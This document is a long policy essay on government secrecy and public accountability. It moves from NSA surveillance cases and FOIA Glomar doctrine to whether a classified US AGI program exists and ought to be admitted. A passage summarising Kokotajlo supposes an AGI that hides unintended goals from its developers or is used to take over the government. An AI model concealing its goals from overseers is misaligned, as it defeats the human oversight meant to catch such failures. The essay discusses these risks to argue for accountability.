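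The government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation of section 215 by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011, after officials had prepared classified briefing papers on the program. The judges disagreed, because many members had not known about the program and the public had not known at all. Secret briefings let some members supervise a program, but the executive branch can't treat a vote by a mostly uninformed Congress as consent.

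The effects of the leak and the confirmation are hard to separate, because Clapper would almost certainly not have confirmed the program without the leak. The failed AT&T case suggests that press reports alone were not enough to overcome the government's secrecy claims. But the comparison is imperfect, because *USA Today* relied on unnamed sources while the *Guardian* printed a court order. If the government had refused to say whether the order was genuine, the ACLU might still have persuaded a judge that it was.

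*Obama v. Klayman* is better evidence of the effect of confirmation, because what customers could prove depended largely on which company the government had named. Larry Klayman, a lawyer, challenged the same program after the same leak, and a trial judge ruled that it was probably unconstitutional. But he and his fellow plaintiffs were customers of Verizon Wireless, and the government had confirmed only the order to Verizon Business Network Services. In August 2015 the D.C. Circuit set aside the judge's order because they had not adequately shown that the NSA had collected their records. When Klayman added a customer of the confirmed company, the trial judge ruled for that customer, but the appeals court suspended the order and the program ended soon afterwards.

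The leak and the confirmation together let Congress debate the program openly. In July 2013 the House rejected an amendment to cut off money for the bulk collection, by 217 votes to 205. Every member could know what the vote was about, unlike the members who voted for "expediting production" in 1944. Congress ended the program with the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, less than a month after the Second Circuit's ruling.

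### The Polish site that everyone knew about

*United States v. Husayn* (2022), also known as *United States v. Zubaydah*, concerned a CIA site in Poland that was an open secret. Abu Zubaydah wanted evidence from two former CIA contractors for Polish prosecutors. By then, the European Court of Human Rights had found that the CIA had held him in Poland, and a former Polish president had publicly discussed Poland's cooperation with the CIA.

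Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that confirmation from the contractors would be close to confirmation from the CIA, and could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services that expect the agency to keep their cooperation secret. Six justices ordered the dismissal of Abu Zubaydah's request. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location was privileged, but thought the contractors could testify about his treatment without revealing where it took place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought it made no sense to protect a fact the whole world knew. He suspected the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

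Kagan's approach seems the most sensible, because it would have kept the CIA's promise to its partner while giving Abu Zubaydah some of his evidence. The case is narrower than the telephone litigation, since he sought evidence for a foreign investigation and had not asked the justices to rule on the CIA's conduct. But it shows that public knowledge of a secret may count for little in an American court. The British tribunal, by contrast, treated the government's failure to publicly acknowledge its data programs as one reason they were unlawful.

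### Deeks and the double black box

In her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, asks who could check the government's classified uses of AI. Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain in a podcast about the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*, that the outer box is the secrecy around national security work. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning may be opaque even to people with full access. A senator cleared to see the program may still find that officials can't fully explain how their system reached its conclusions.

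Deeks wants to rely heavily on the people who already check classified policy. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article about the book, she lists Congress, the courts, executive branch lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She also wants alternatives, and concedes that there is "no one silver bullet". In a 2020 law review article, she identified technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies as outsiders who could help check secret programs.

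Congress could do more than it did in 1944. In a 2023 article for the website Lawfare, Deeks proposed a law modeled on the covert action statute. It would require the president to approve certain high-risk uses of AI and notify Congress. This would improve on the Manhattan Project, because officials would have to put the decision in writing and tell some members about it. But the covert action statute lets a president restrict notice to eight congressional leaders, about as many as Stimson told. They would need their own experts to make use of what they heard. Elmer Thomas did not understand fission, and Rockefeller could not get help with a surveillance program that was probably simpler than an advanced AI system.

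The courts look less promising as a check on unacknowledged programs. Amnesty could not show that a public law had been used against it, and people affected by a classified AI system might not know it existed. The secret surveillance court did not have this problem, since the government brought its applications there. But for years it approved a program that the Second Circuit, after hearing from both sides, later found unlawful. A secret court would probably need to appoint cleared lawyers to argue against the government. The USA Freedom Act moved toward this by letting the surveillance court call on outside lawyers in important cases.

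Executive branch lawyers and inspectors general can examine an unacknowledged program from the inside. A Justice Department official's objections helped end the NSA's watch lists in 1973. But government lawyers also defended the broad reading of section 215 for years, so their access doesn't guarantee independence. Whistleblowers can be more independent, but they have more trouble disclosing what they know legally. Snowden's leak led to the confirmation, the lawsuits and the new law, but he disclosed far more than the telephone program and faces criminal charges. A contractor on a special access program who wanted to show its records to Congress rather than leak them would have to ask permission from the Pentagon office that manages such programs.

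Technology companies can help hold a secret program to account because they often know about it before the public does, but they may have little reason to object. The surveillance court noted in August 2013 that no telephone company had ever challenged an order to hand over its customers' records, although the law allowed it. A company whose own AI system is part of a classified program would have even more to lose by resisting, because the government would be its customer.

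Allies have a mixed record of holding secret programs to account. British scientists knew about the bomb when almost all of Congress did not, but their government was a partner in the project and had no reason to expose it. The evidence Abu Zubaydah sought stayed secret because the CIA wanted to protect a foreign partner. Yet the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland for its part in his detention, even though the CIA refused to confirm that the detention site there existed.

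## Does a classified AGI program exist, and would the public be told?

As of December 2026, the public does not know whether the United States has a classified program to build AGI. None of the official statements quoted below confirms or denies one. This does not show whether one exists, because officials would have nothing to announce if there were no program, and staff would have to keep quiet if the Pentagon were running one as an unacknowledged special access program.

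The government has been much more open about its other work on AI, some of which could turn into a classified AGI program without any new announcement.

### What is already public

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, publicly called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The commission has no power to start a program, so its advice shows only that some people close to Congress wanted one. If the government did secretly follow the advice, though, the program would be a fairly shallow secret, because anyone who had read the advice would know what to ask about.

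A year later the Trump administration compared a different program to the Manhattan Project. The executive order that created it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform for AI experiments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the aim as speeding up scientific discovery. President Trump announced the Genesis Mission on the day he created it, so unlike the Manhattan Project, its existence was never secret. But some of the same laboratories also do classified work, and the announcement does not cover everything they use their computers for.

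The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies are closer to a classified AGI program. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would run companies' AI systems on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds Oracle. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it was paying them.

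Anthropic was not on the list. It had refused to let the military use its Claude models without restriction for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Outsiders could follow this dispute because both sides admitted they were negotiating over military use of the models.

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was planning to let companies train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes the report. Until then, models on classified networks could answer questions about secret documents but were not trained on them. The Pentagon would combine a copy of a company's model with classified data in an accredited data center, and training would embed information from surveillance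 reports and battlefield assessments in the model. Only company employees with security clearances could see the data, and only in rare cases. The Pentagon intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

Neither an unnamed official's account nor a plan would officially confirm that a classified AGI program exists. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had shared details about early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". But the Pentagon could tune a model for military use without training it on classified data.

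Officials have also announced some AI work while keeping its contents secret. A June 2026 executive order provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*). The public therefore knows that the government plans these tests, but not what they measure.

None of this amounts to a program to build AGI. The companies build the models, and the military adapts and uses them. But a government can acquire AGI by operating a system that somebody else built. If a model on a classified network became as good as human experts at essentially all cognitive work, the Pentagon would be operating AGI under agreements it had already announced. Officials could truthfully say they had disclosed the agreements, while the public didn't know the most important fact, that the model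 had reached that level. This would matter far more if the military had a version nobody else could use than if the company sold the same model to everyone.

### "Super intelligence" as the official word for AI

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the order, which requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms people at every cognitive task, which is a higher standard than AGI.

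The Navy applies the new term to everything federal law already called artificial intelligence, according to Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026). The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, so software that predicts when a ship's engine will need repair could qualify. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the order also asks the president's science adviser to write a federal definition.

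The name of the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is not evidence of an AGI program. On November 13 the Pentagon gave that name to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which dates from 2021. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the office's existing programs continue under the new name. They include the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* (UA.News) describes another, GenAI.mil, which gives service members access to commercial AI models.

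The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is a task force for coordinating federal AI policy, though its name sounds military. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would reach out to consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others. The choice of Clayton may mean the administration regards AI largely as a security matter, but nothing in the announced membership or duties suggests the group will build AI systems.

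The new term could make a real AGI program harder to recognize. Cameron Stanley, who leads the renamed Pentagon office, said its mission was to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence". He might have meant AGI, but under the order he would have to use the same words for an ordinary chatbot.

The change also complicates searches for government records. The Navy is not changing documents it has already published, according to *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026), so a researcher has to search for both the old and new terms. Even "AGI" is an unreliable search term. NASA discussed AGI in a 2021 ethics framework, but when reporters later asked about emails from a public records request, a spokeswoman replied that the term "could now be viewed as generative AI", according to FedScoop's *NASA appears to step back from the term 'artificial general intelligence'*.

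### What proposals for an AGI project say about disclosure

Published plans for a government AGI project deal mostly with protecting it from spies and keeping its systems under control. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. *The Project*, an essay in his *Situational Awareness*, describes a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location. He cites the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact on nuclear weapons between Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, as a possible model for cooperation with allies.

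Aschenbrenner thinks Congress should know that the project exists. In a footnote he recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, adds "we probably shouldn't repeat that here", and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He does not discuss whether the government should tell the public that the project exists.

Senate confirmation might force the government to admit that the project exists, since nominations are normally public. But the NRO's early directors held public Air Force posts as cover, and a president could likewise nominate the head of an AGI project to an office with a dull name. The project's budget would put more pressure on officials to acknowledge it. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, which would be too much to hide in a budget line like "expediting production".

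Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for the company Gladstone AI about how a national superintelligence project could work. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for oversight that ensures "democratic accountability", with controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear comparison fits an acknowledged project better than a secret one, because the public knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and that the president commands them.

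The published version of their report also shows how an author can disclose a project while withholding its details. It discusses a national superintelligence project but redacts part of the explanation of how the project's systems would be useful against adversaries.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian oversight board of technical experts and wants Congress to give it the legal power to stop the project from training or using a model. She also notes that the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and that the public receives these reports with sensitive material removed.

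Her plan doesn't require anyone to announce that the project exists. A public law creating the board would probably reveal it anyway, just as the 1959 Act put the NSA's name in the statute book. The inspector general's reports might not reveal it, because officials could remove any mention of the project.

She does want the United States to tell the Chinese government if the project stops training its most advanced models because of an imminent catastrophic risk, ideally with evidence of the dangerous capabilities. Under her plan, Beijing could learn about the project's most serious problem before American voters knew the project existed. This is probably an oversight, since her subject is safety, but it shows why a plan for an AGI project needs to specify what the public will learn.

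### Would a program stay secret, and would officials announce it?

A full-scale AGI project would leave traces. Harris and Harris think the government may need a secure data center that uses about a gigawatt of electricity. Power companies, chip suppliers and the researchers' former colleagues would probably notice, as members of Congress noticed the Manhattan Project. But AI companies are building huge data centers for themselves, so outsiders might not know which one was the government's. A smaller program that adapted a company's existing model might not need a new site.

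Weak evidence suggests that no large program existed in early 2025. Harris and Harris had spoken to intelligence professionals, employees of leading AI companies and dozens of congressional offices, and they still described a national project as something the country might launch. One former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". But people inside an unacknowledged program could not have told them about it, and their evidence is now more than a year and a half old.

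If a program exists, the laws on special access programs require officials to notify certain members of Congress, but not the public. Even employees of the companies involved might not know how the government was using their work. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked the company's chief executive to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times.

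The Trump administration's habit of publicizing its AI programs is only weak evidence that it would announce an AGI program, because we can't tell from the announced programs whether it has others that it hasn't announced. A president might also want credit for building AGI but wait until the project had succeeded to announce it. Truman didn't acknowledge the atomic bomb until the day of the attack on Hiroshima.

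Officials could also worry about how other countries would react. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary threatening military action because the adversary thinks the project is close to giving the United States a decisive advantage. An administration with this worry would have a reason to delay an announcement, but it would also have to consider what the adversary might do after discovering the project on its own.

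### A reporter asks for the records

Suppose the Defense Department is secretly building AGI at a site in Nevada. Two engineers tell a reporter about it, and she sends the department a FOIA request for the program's contracts, annual budget and safety test results.

The department gives a Glomar response, so she does not learn whether the engineers were right. She appeals within the department, loses, and sues in Washington. A senior official tells the court in a sworn declaration that any other answer would reveal whether the United States was building AGI, and that foreign governments could then speed up their own work or try to sabotage the program.

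Her best chance is to prove that the government has already acknowledged the program, but none of her evidence passes the *Fitzgibbon* test.

| Her evidence | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The engineers' account, printed in her newspaper | A leak is not an official statement. |
| A senator's public hint about the program | Members of Congress cannot acknowledge it for the Defense Department. |
| An Energy Department letter about power for the site | A different department cannot acknowledge it either. |
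| The commission's 2024 recommendation | The commission proposed a program and did not confirm that one existed. |
| A Pentagon official's comment about "Super Intelligence" | The term covers any kind of AI. |

The reporter could also argue that the department's explanation is implausible, as the ACLU successfully did in the drone case. She could say that a department that runs advanced AI on its classified networks must have some interest in AGI. The judge might agree but still rule against her, because an interest in AGI does not show that the department is building it. In the Second Circuit, a judge could at least consider the Energy Department's letter.

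She might do better with a broader request for any records that mention AGI. The department could hardly refuse to say whether it had some, because people in government and industry discuss the subject so widely. But she would probably receive conference papers and newsletters, and would still learn nothing more about the site in Nevada.

### The same request after a one-line admission

Now suppose the deputy secretary of defense publishes one sentence, "The Department of Defense has a classified program to develop artificial general intelligence," and the reporter files the same request the next day.

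The statement is official and documented, and it establishes that the program exists. A large program needs contracts and a budget, so a judge would probably not let the department refuse to say whether it has records of them.

Her request for the safety test results could still fail. The deputy secretary did not mention any tests, so the department could argue that confirming or denying that results exist would reveal how far the program had progressed. If the judge agreed, the reporter would not even learn whether anyone had tested the system.

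She may not get the contracts and the budget either. As the ACLU found in the drone case, the department can still argue that every page is classified, and it might try a "no number, no list" response.

So the reporter could win the argument that the program exists and still receive no documents. But she could then report its existence without relying on anonymous engineers. Members of Congress without access to the program could ask about it in public, and the department would have to defend withholding the contracts instead of refusing to say whether there are any.

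The result depends heavily on the wording. If the deputy secretary had announced a "super intelligence program", the sentence would not help her, because the department now uses that term for all its AI. It is also unclear what an official who follows Trump's order should call AGI.

If Clayton had made the statement as director of national intelligence, it probably would not bind the Defense Department, which he does not run, unless the president had authorized him to speak for the department. If the reporter then asked for records about a particular company's part in the program, the department could give a new Glomar response, because the statement named no companies.

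### The Intercept's lawsuit over AI contracts

A FOIA case from 2026 shows what a requester can obtain when the government has already made its deals public. In July 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI for national security. The news site The Intercept later sued for records of the military's AI contracts. The suit produced records on the military's relationship with all four companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

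One of the released documents, which is heavily redacted, shows that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would decline its requests as rarely as possible. AI companies usually train their models to decline some requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the clause appears in an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years.

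OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesman said the document seemed to be an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contract documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. In a separate document dated February 6, OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number.

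The government's lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. By then The Intercept had contacted OpenAI for comment.

Readers of the September 2026 article could not be sure what the final contract required, but they knew which clause was in dispute, and both OpenAI and the Pentagon had to respond to questions about it. The reporter asking about Nevada could not get the Pentagon to confirm that a contract existed before the one-line admission. Even after it, she might learn less than The Intercept did, because an AGI program's contracts would probably be more highly classified than these.

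## Is admitting that an AGI program exists the least that accountability requires?

The case for making a government admit to an AGI program rests on a short argument:

1. Public accountability requires people outside a program who can demand an account of it.
2. Nobody can demand an account of a program they do not know exists.
3. So a government that runs a classified AGI program must admit that the program exists.

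Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, similarly argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that people cannot hold officials to account without knowing what the officials are doing and why. The argument is nearly right, but it has two gaps. Members of Congress with access to the program can demand an account while the public knows nothing. People can also learn that a program exists from a leak, without any official admitting it.

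### Do cleared overseers count as outsiders?

Suppose the secretary of defense has told the armed services and appropriations committees about a classified AGI program. The committee members are outside the program, and they can question its managers and try to cut its budget. A defender of secrecy could argue that accountability doesn't require telling any other outsiders.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that such overseers can do the job. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that lawmakers and judges lack the information they need and can't tell how much harm a disclosure would cause. Even the committees that oversee intelligence may not know about a program. After the press revealed President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping, Senator Ron Wyden complained that most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had learned of it from the news.

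Sagar's main objection would remain even with better access. In an earlier article, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), he argues that sharing secrets with overseers only moves the risk of abuse from one set of officials to another. Alexander Hamilton argued that Congress could safely control the army's funding because at least one member would notice a conspiracy and warn the voters, but a member of a secret committee isn't free to warn anyone. The committee must decide as a group what to reveal, so a majority from the president's party can protect him, and a majority from the other party can use his secrets against him.

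Cleared overseers can still be useful, as the commissioner who inspected Britain's bulk datasets was. But voters can't judge the overseers while the whole subject is secret, so for public accountability, the outsiders must include the public.

### Learning of a program without an admission

People can set rules for programs they have never heard of. Congress could require every federal AGI project, secret or not, to let an independent engineer test its models. Voters could support or oppose that law without knowing whether any such project existed, but they couldn't find out whether anyone was obeying it.

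The public could also ask for an account later. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that publicity about a decision eventually stops doing harm, after which the public can safely judge it. Americans judged the Manhattan Project this way after Hiroshima. But Sagar points out that Bentham saw hardly any time limit on secrets about defense and foreign relations. And officials decide when publicity has become harmless. Sagar's other objection, borrowed from Alexis de Tocqueville, is that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late.

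Leaks can inform the public sooner than official admission does. Canadians learned about their signals intelligence agency from a television documentary, and Americans learned the details of the NSA's telephone program from Edward Snowden. Both groups could demand answers before their governments had admitted anything. Strictly speaking, accountability requires public knowledge, and official admission is only one way to provide it.

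But leaks are a poor substitute for an admission. American courts don't treat a leak as official acknowledgment, and officials can refuse to discuss one. Sagar worries that relying on leaks makes democratic oversight depend on private institutions and the personal virtues of a few people. He thinks leaking is justified only under certain conditions, according to Noden (2016), in *Politics*. An AGI program might also have few people who could leak, because its AI systems could do much of the research. And the chance that an employee might break the law hardly makes a government accountable. A government that wants to be sure the public knows about the program has to acknowledge it.

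### Could the public debate the secrecy instead?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a possible alternative to admitting that the program exists. His article *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), quoted in Chinen's *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009), is about policies that citizens cannot evaluate "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Chinen's example is the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before Pearl Harbor. If they had revealed what they were reading, Japan could have changed its codes. Thompson argues that officials may keep a secret if the public can debate the decision to keep it. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* states this principle as "second order publicity about first order secrecy".

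Thompson and Amy Gutmann had proposed a similar test in 1996. Officials could keep a policy's details secret, but they had to disclose the policy itself and admit that they were withholding details. Citizens could then decide in advance whether the policy was justified, and review the details afterwards. When Sagar applies the test to secret prisons, a president would need the public's approval for having them but would not have to discuss any particular one.

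Whether this test requires the government to admit that an AGI program exists depends on how one describes the policy. If the policy is "the United States is building AGI in secret", the public can't debate it until the government admits to the program. But if the policy is "the United States may develop military technology in secret", officials could argue that the public has already had its chance to debate it, because Congress has passed published laws that allow unacknowledged programs.

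Immanuel Kant's test for political conduct has the same problem. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity, but an action passes more easily when its principle is described more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against the mafia. The police can't announce the date, but they could announce that they carry out surprise operations. It defends Glomar responses in the same way, as long as the public can discuss the permitted grounds for refusing an answer and there are procedural checks.

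A general debate works much less well for AGI than for police operations. People can judge surprise operations by their results over many years, whereas the first successful AGI program might matter more than all the later ones. Congress also wrote its rules for special access programs with other technologies in mind. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that published general powers did not give enough notice of the bulk data programs.

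Sagar has a different objection to Thompson and Gutmann's test. Sometimes even discussing why something should be secret would reveal the secret. Because the executive branch decides when that is the case, it could avoid the debate whenever it liked. This is a serious problem if officials apply the test case by case, but less serious if Congress debates AGI in advance and passes a law requiring the executive to acknowledge any AGI program it starts.

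Officials might instead argue that secrecy is necessary for the country's survival. According to Mokrosinska, the writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project on this ground, calling self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". She replies that if officials may override democratic rules when a threat is serious enough, they will keep lowering the threshold as new threats appear. She also denies that officials have the authority to keep a secret just because citizens may later find no reason to regret it. Even the lenient standard of approval in hindsight requires officials to admit eventually that a program exists, because citizens can't judge a program they don't know about.

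### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, thinks it would be dangerous to tell the public about AGI only after it has been built. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that the public typically hears of an AI capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use the system to automate their research and build more powerful systems.

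Kokotajlo mainly has in mind a private company that keeps its AGI project secret from the public but tells the White House. He thinks even a company with bad intentions would do this, because a president who already knew about the project would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

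He sees two main dangers. The AI might have goals its developers did not intend and hide them, while the people in charge believed it was safe. Or it might do exactly what they wanted, and they could use it to take over the government.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would cause a race that someone would win by neglecting safety. He now thinks that the race is happening anyway, and he asks for far more than an admission that a project exists. When an AI company's systems reached agreed scores on certain tests, it would have to publish its best internal results. It would also have to:

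- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally
- publish a "safety case" explaining why it did not think it was endangering the public
- let its employees criticize the safety case in public without approval.

He would not let the public have the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run.

Kokotajlo concedes that his plan would help some bad actors learn things sooner, and he isn't confident in the details. Giving 10,000 outsiders access to a classified program would come close to declassifying it. The government could instead clear a few hundred researchers and publish a censored safety case, but then the public would again have to trust overseers whose work it couldn't see.

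If Kokotajlo is right that the dangers arise because too few people examine the AI, admitting that the program exists would do little to reduce them directly. An admission wouldn't give anyone else access to the AI, but outsiders could then start asking for it.

### Thieves, saboteurs and rivals

An AGI program would be a very attractive target, so admitting that one exists could do more harm than acknowledging an ordinary office. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes the threats such a program would face. The weights might take up terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. The best state espionage groups have more than a thousand people. Some could attack the program's computers while others recruited its employees, tampered with its hardware or measured the building's power use for clues about the model. As a last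 resort, they could attack the building. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, also expects that the data centers would need protection against sabotage or outright attack.

These are good reasons to hide where the program is and who works on it, but weaker reasons to hide that it exists. As Tschirhart and Stockton point out, the leading AI companies have said publicly that they are trying to build AGI, and foreign governments already have reason to steal from them. A thief would learn from a one-line admission that the government also had something worth stealing, but not which building to watch or which engineer to bribe.

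An admission could also lead rivals to speed up their own work. If Chinese leaders were divided over whether to pay for a huge AGI program, news of an American one would help the officials who wanted it. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, fear that a secret military program would itself set off an arms race. They want an openly declared civilian program modeled on Apollo. They argue that secret, centralized development would put power in the hands of a few people and make the public more suspicious of AI.

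But their argument doesn't show that admitting to a classified program would calm anyone. Much more about Apollo was public than the fact that it existed. If the Pentagon revealed only that it was building AGI in secret, China would learn enough to be alarmed but nothing that might reassure it.

Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out about an AGI project whether or not the American public does. He points out that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project.

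This reply is strongest when the rival has excellent spies. A small state or a terrorist group might know nothing about an AGI program until officials announced it. If the program achieved the security that Tschirhart and Stockton think it would need, even China might not find out about it. Spies' reports also leave room for doubt, which an official statement would remove.

The reply also applies better to a program's existence than to its results. A rival that knows about the program may not know whether it is succeeding. If the United States announced that it had built AGI, every other government would learn that it could be done. Publishing test scores, as Kokotajlo demands, is therefore riskier than admitting only that the program exists, though he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

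On balance, the danger from rivals is a good reason to word an admission carefully, and perhaps to delay it briefly during a crisis. But it doesn't justify hiding the program's existence indefinitely, because if the most capable rival probably knows already, the secrecy mainly keeps American voters from knowing.

### Speed, private companies and an unclear starting line

The NRO operated for 31 years before the government acknowledged it, and there was still time afterwards to investigate its building and finances. An AGI program could succeed much faster. If it took something like three to nine months, the ordinary ways of finding out about it would be too slow. James Connell waited about eight years from his FOIA request to the CIA until the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. In a few months of silence, a few people might decide how to use AGI and whom it should obey, and voters might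 not be able to reverse their decisions, so those months would not necessarily harm voters less than the NRO's 31 years did.

Private companies would probably do much of the work on AGI. An analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, summarized in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which governments designed and built under strict control. It adds that officials can track nuclear materials much more easily than AI models, which people can copy and transfer. An admission that covered only the government's part might therefore leave out most of the work. FOIA wouldn't make up for this, because it covers federal agencies' records, not companies' own files.

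In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticizes how nuclear analogies shape AI policy. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to how the comparison applies to command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project itself. A president can order a nuclear launch alone and kill millions of people. The heads of AI companies also make very large decisions alone, but the harm would come later and less directly, from people misusing the models those companies release. Gibbons still finds the analogy helpful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

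Her example also shows what people can do when a government admits who is in charge. Americans know that the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Polls have found that most are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed bills to limit that power. If one official or executive controlled a secret AGI program, nobody outside the program could object to the arrangement.

A spy agency usually has a founding order and a name, but an AGI program might not have a clear beginning. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge without formally nationalizing the AI companies. It might treat them like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, form a joint venture with them or encourage them to merge "voluntarily". Officials could keep saying that the government was only buying a service.

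A law could deal with this by tying the duty to specific events. The government might have to make an announcement when it first pays for or directs the training of a model meant to match human experts at essentially all cognitive work, and also when it operates a model that has passed agreed tests and that the public can't use. An independent examiner would need to run the tests, since officials could otherwise avoid an announcement by not running them.

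### A one-page admission

The 1992 announcement of the NRO fit on one page, and an admission of an AGI program could too. This draft assumes that the Defense Department runs the program and uses invented names, dates and amounts.

| Draft text | What it would let outsiders do |
|---|---|
| "The Department of Defense has a classified program to develop artificial general intelligence." | Question officials about it in public, and request its contracts without getting a Glomar response about whether it exists. |
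| "This means an AI system at least as good as human experts at essentially all cognitive work." | Distinguish the program from the ordinary software that the government now calls "Super Intelligence". |
| "The program began in March 2027 under a presidential order, which we are publishing today." | Judge whether the order is lawful, and ask whether Congress received the required notice. |
| "Its purpose is to defend the country against cyberattacks. Its staff may not use it to monitor Americans." | Compare anything they later learn about the program with a public promise. |
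| "Ruth Adler directs the program and reports to the secretary of defense. Only the president can approve its use in military operations." | Ask Congress to call Adler to testify, and argue about whether one person should have that power. |
| "Two companies, Calder and Northmoor, are training its models." | Question the companies' executives, and ask for each company's federal contracts by name. |
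| "The armed services and appropriations committees have full access to the program." | Ask the members of those committees what they have done about it, and vote accordingly. |
| "An inspector outside the program tests every model and can stop its training." | Ask whether the inspector has ever used this power, and press for more outside researchers to see the models. |
| "The program will cost $9 billion this year." | Compare it with other spending, and press Congress to cut or increase it. |
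| "Its sites, other staff, methods and test scores remain classified. We will review this every six months." | Debate whether each kind of secrecy is still necessary. |
| "We will tell the public within 30 days if any model meets the definition above." | Demand a say in how the government uses AGI soon after it has it. |

The first sentence alone would meet the minimum that the argument for admission requires, but it would give outsiders little to judge. The order and the limits on the program's use would give them standards to judge it by, and the chain of command would show them whom to question.

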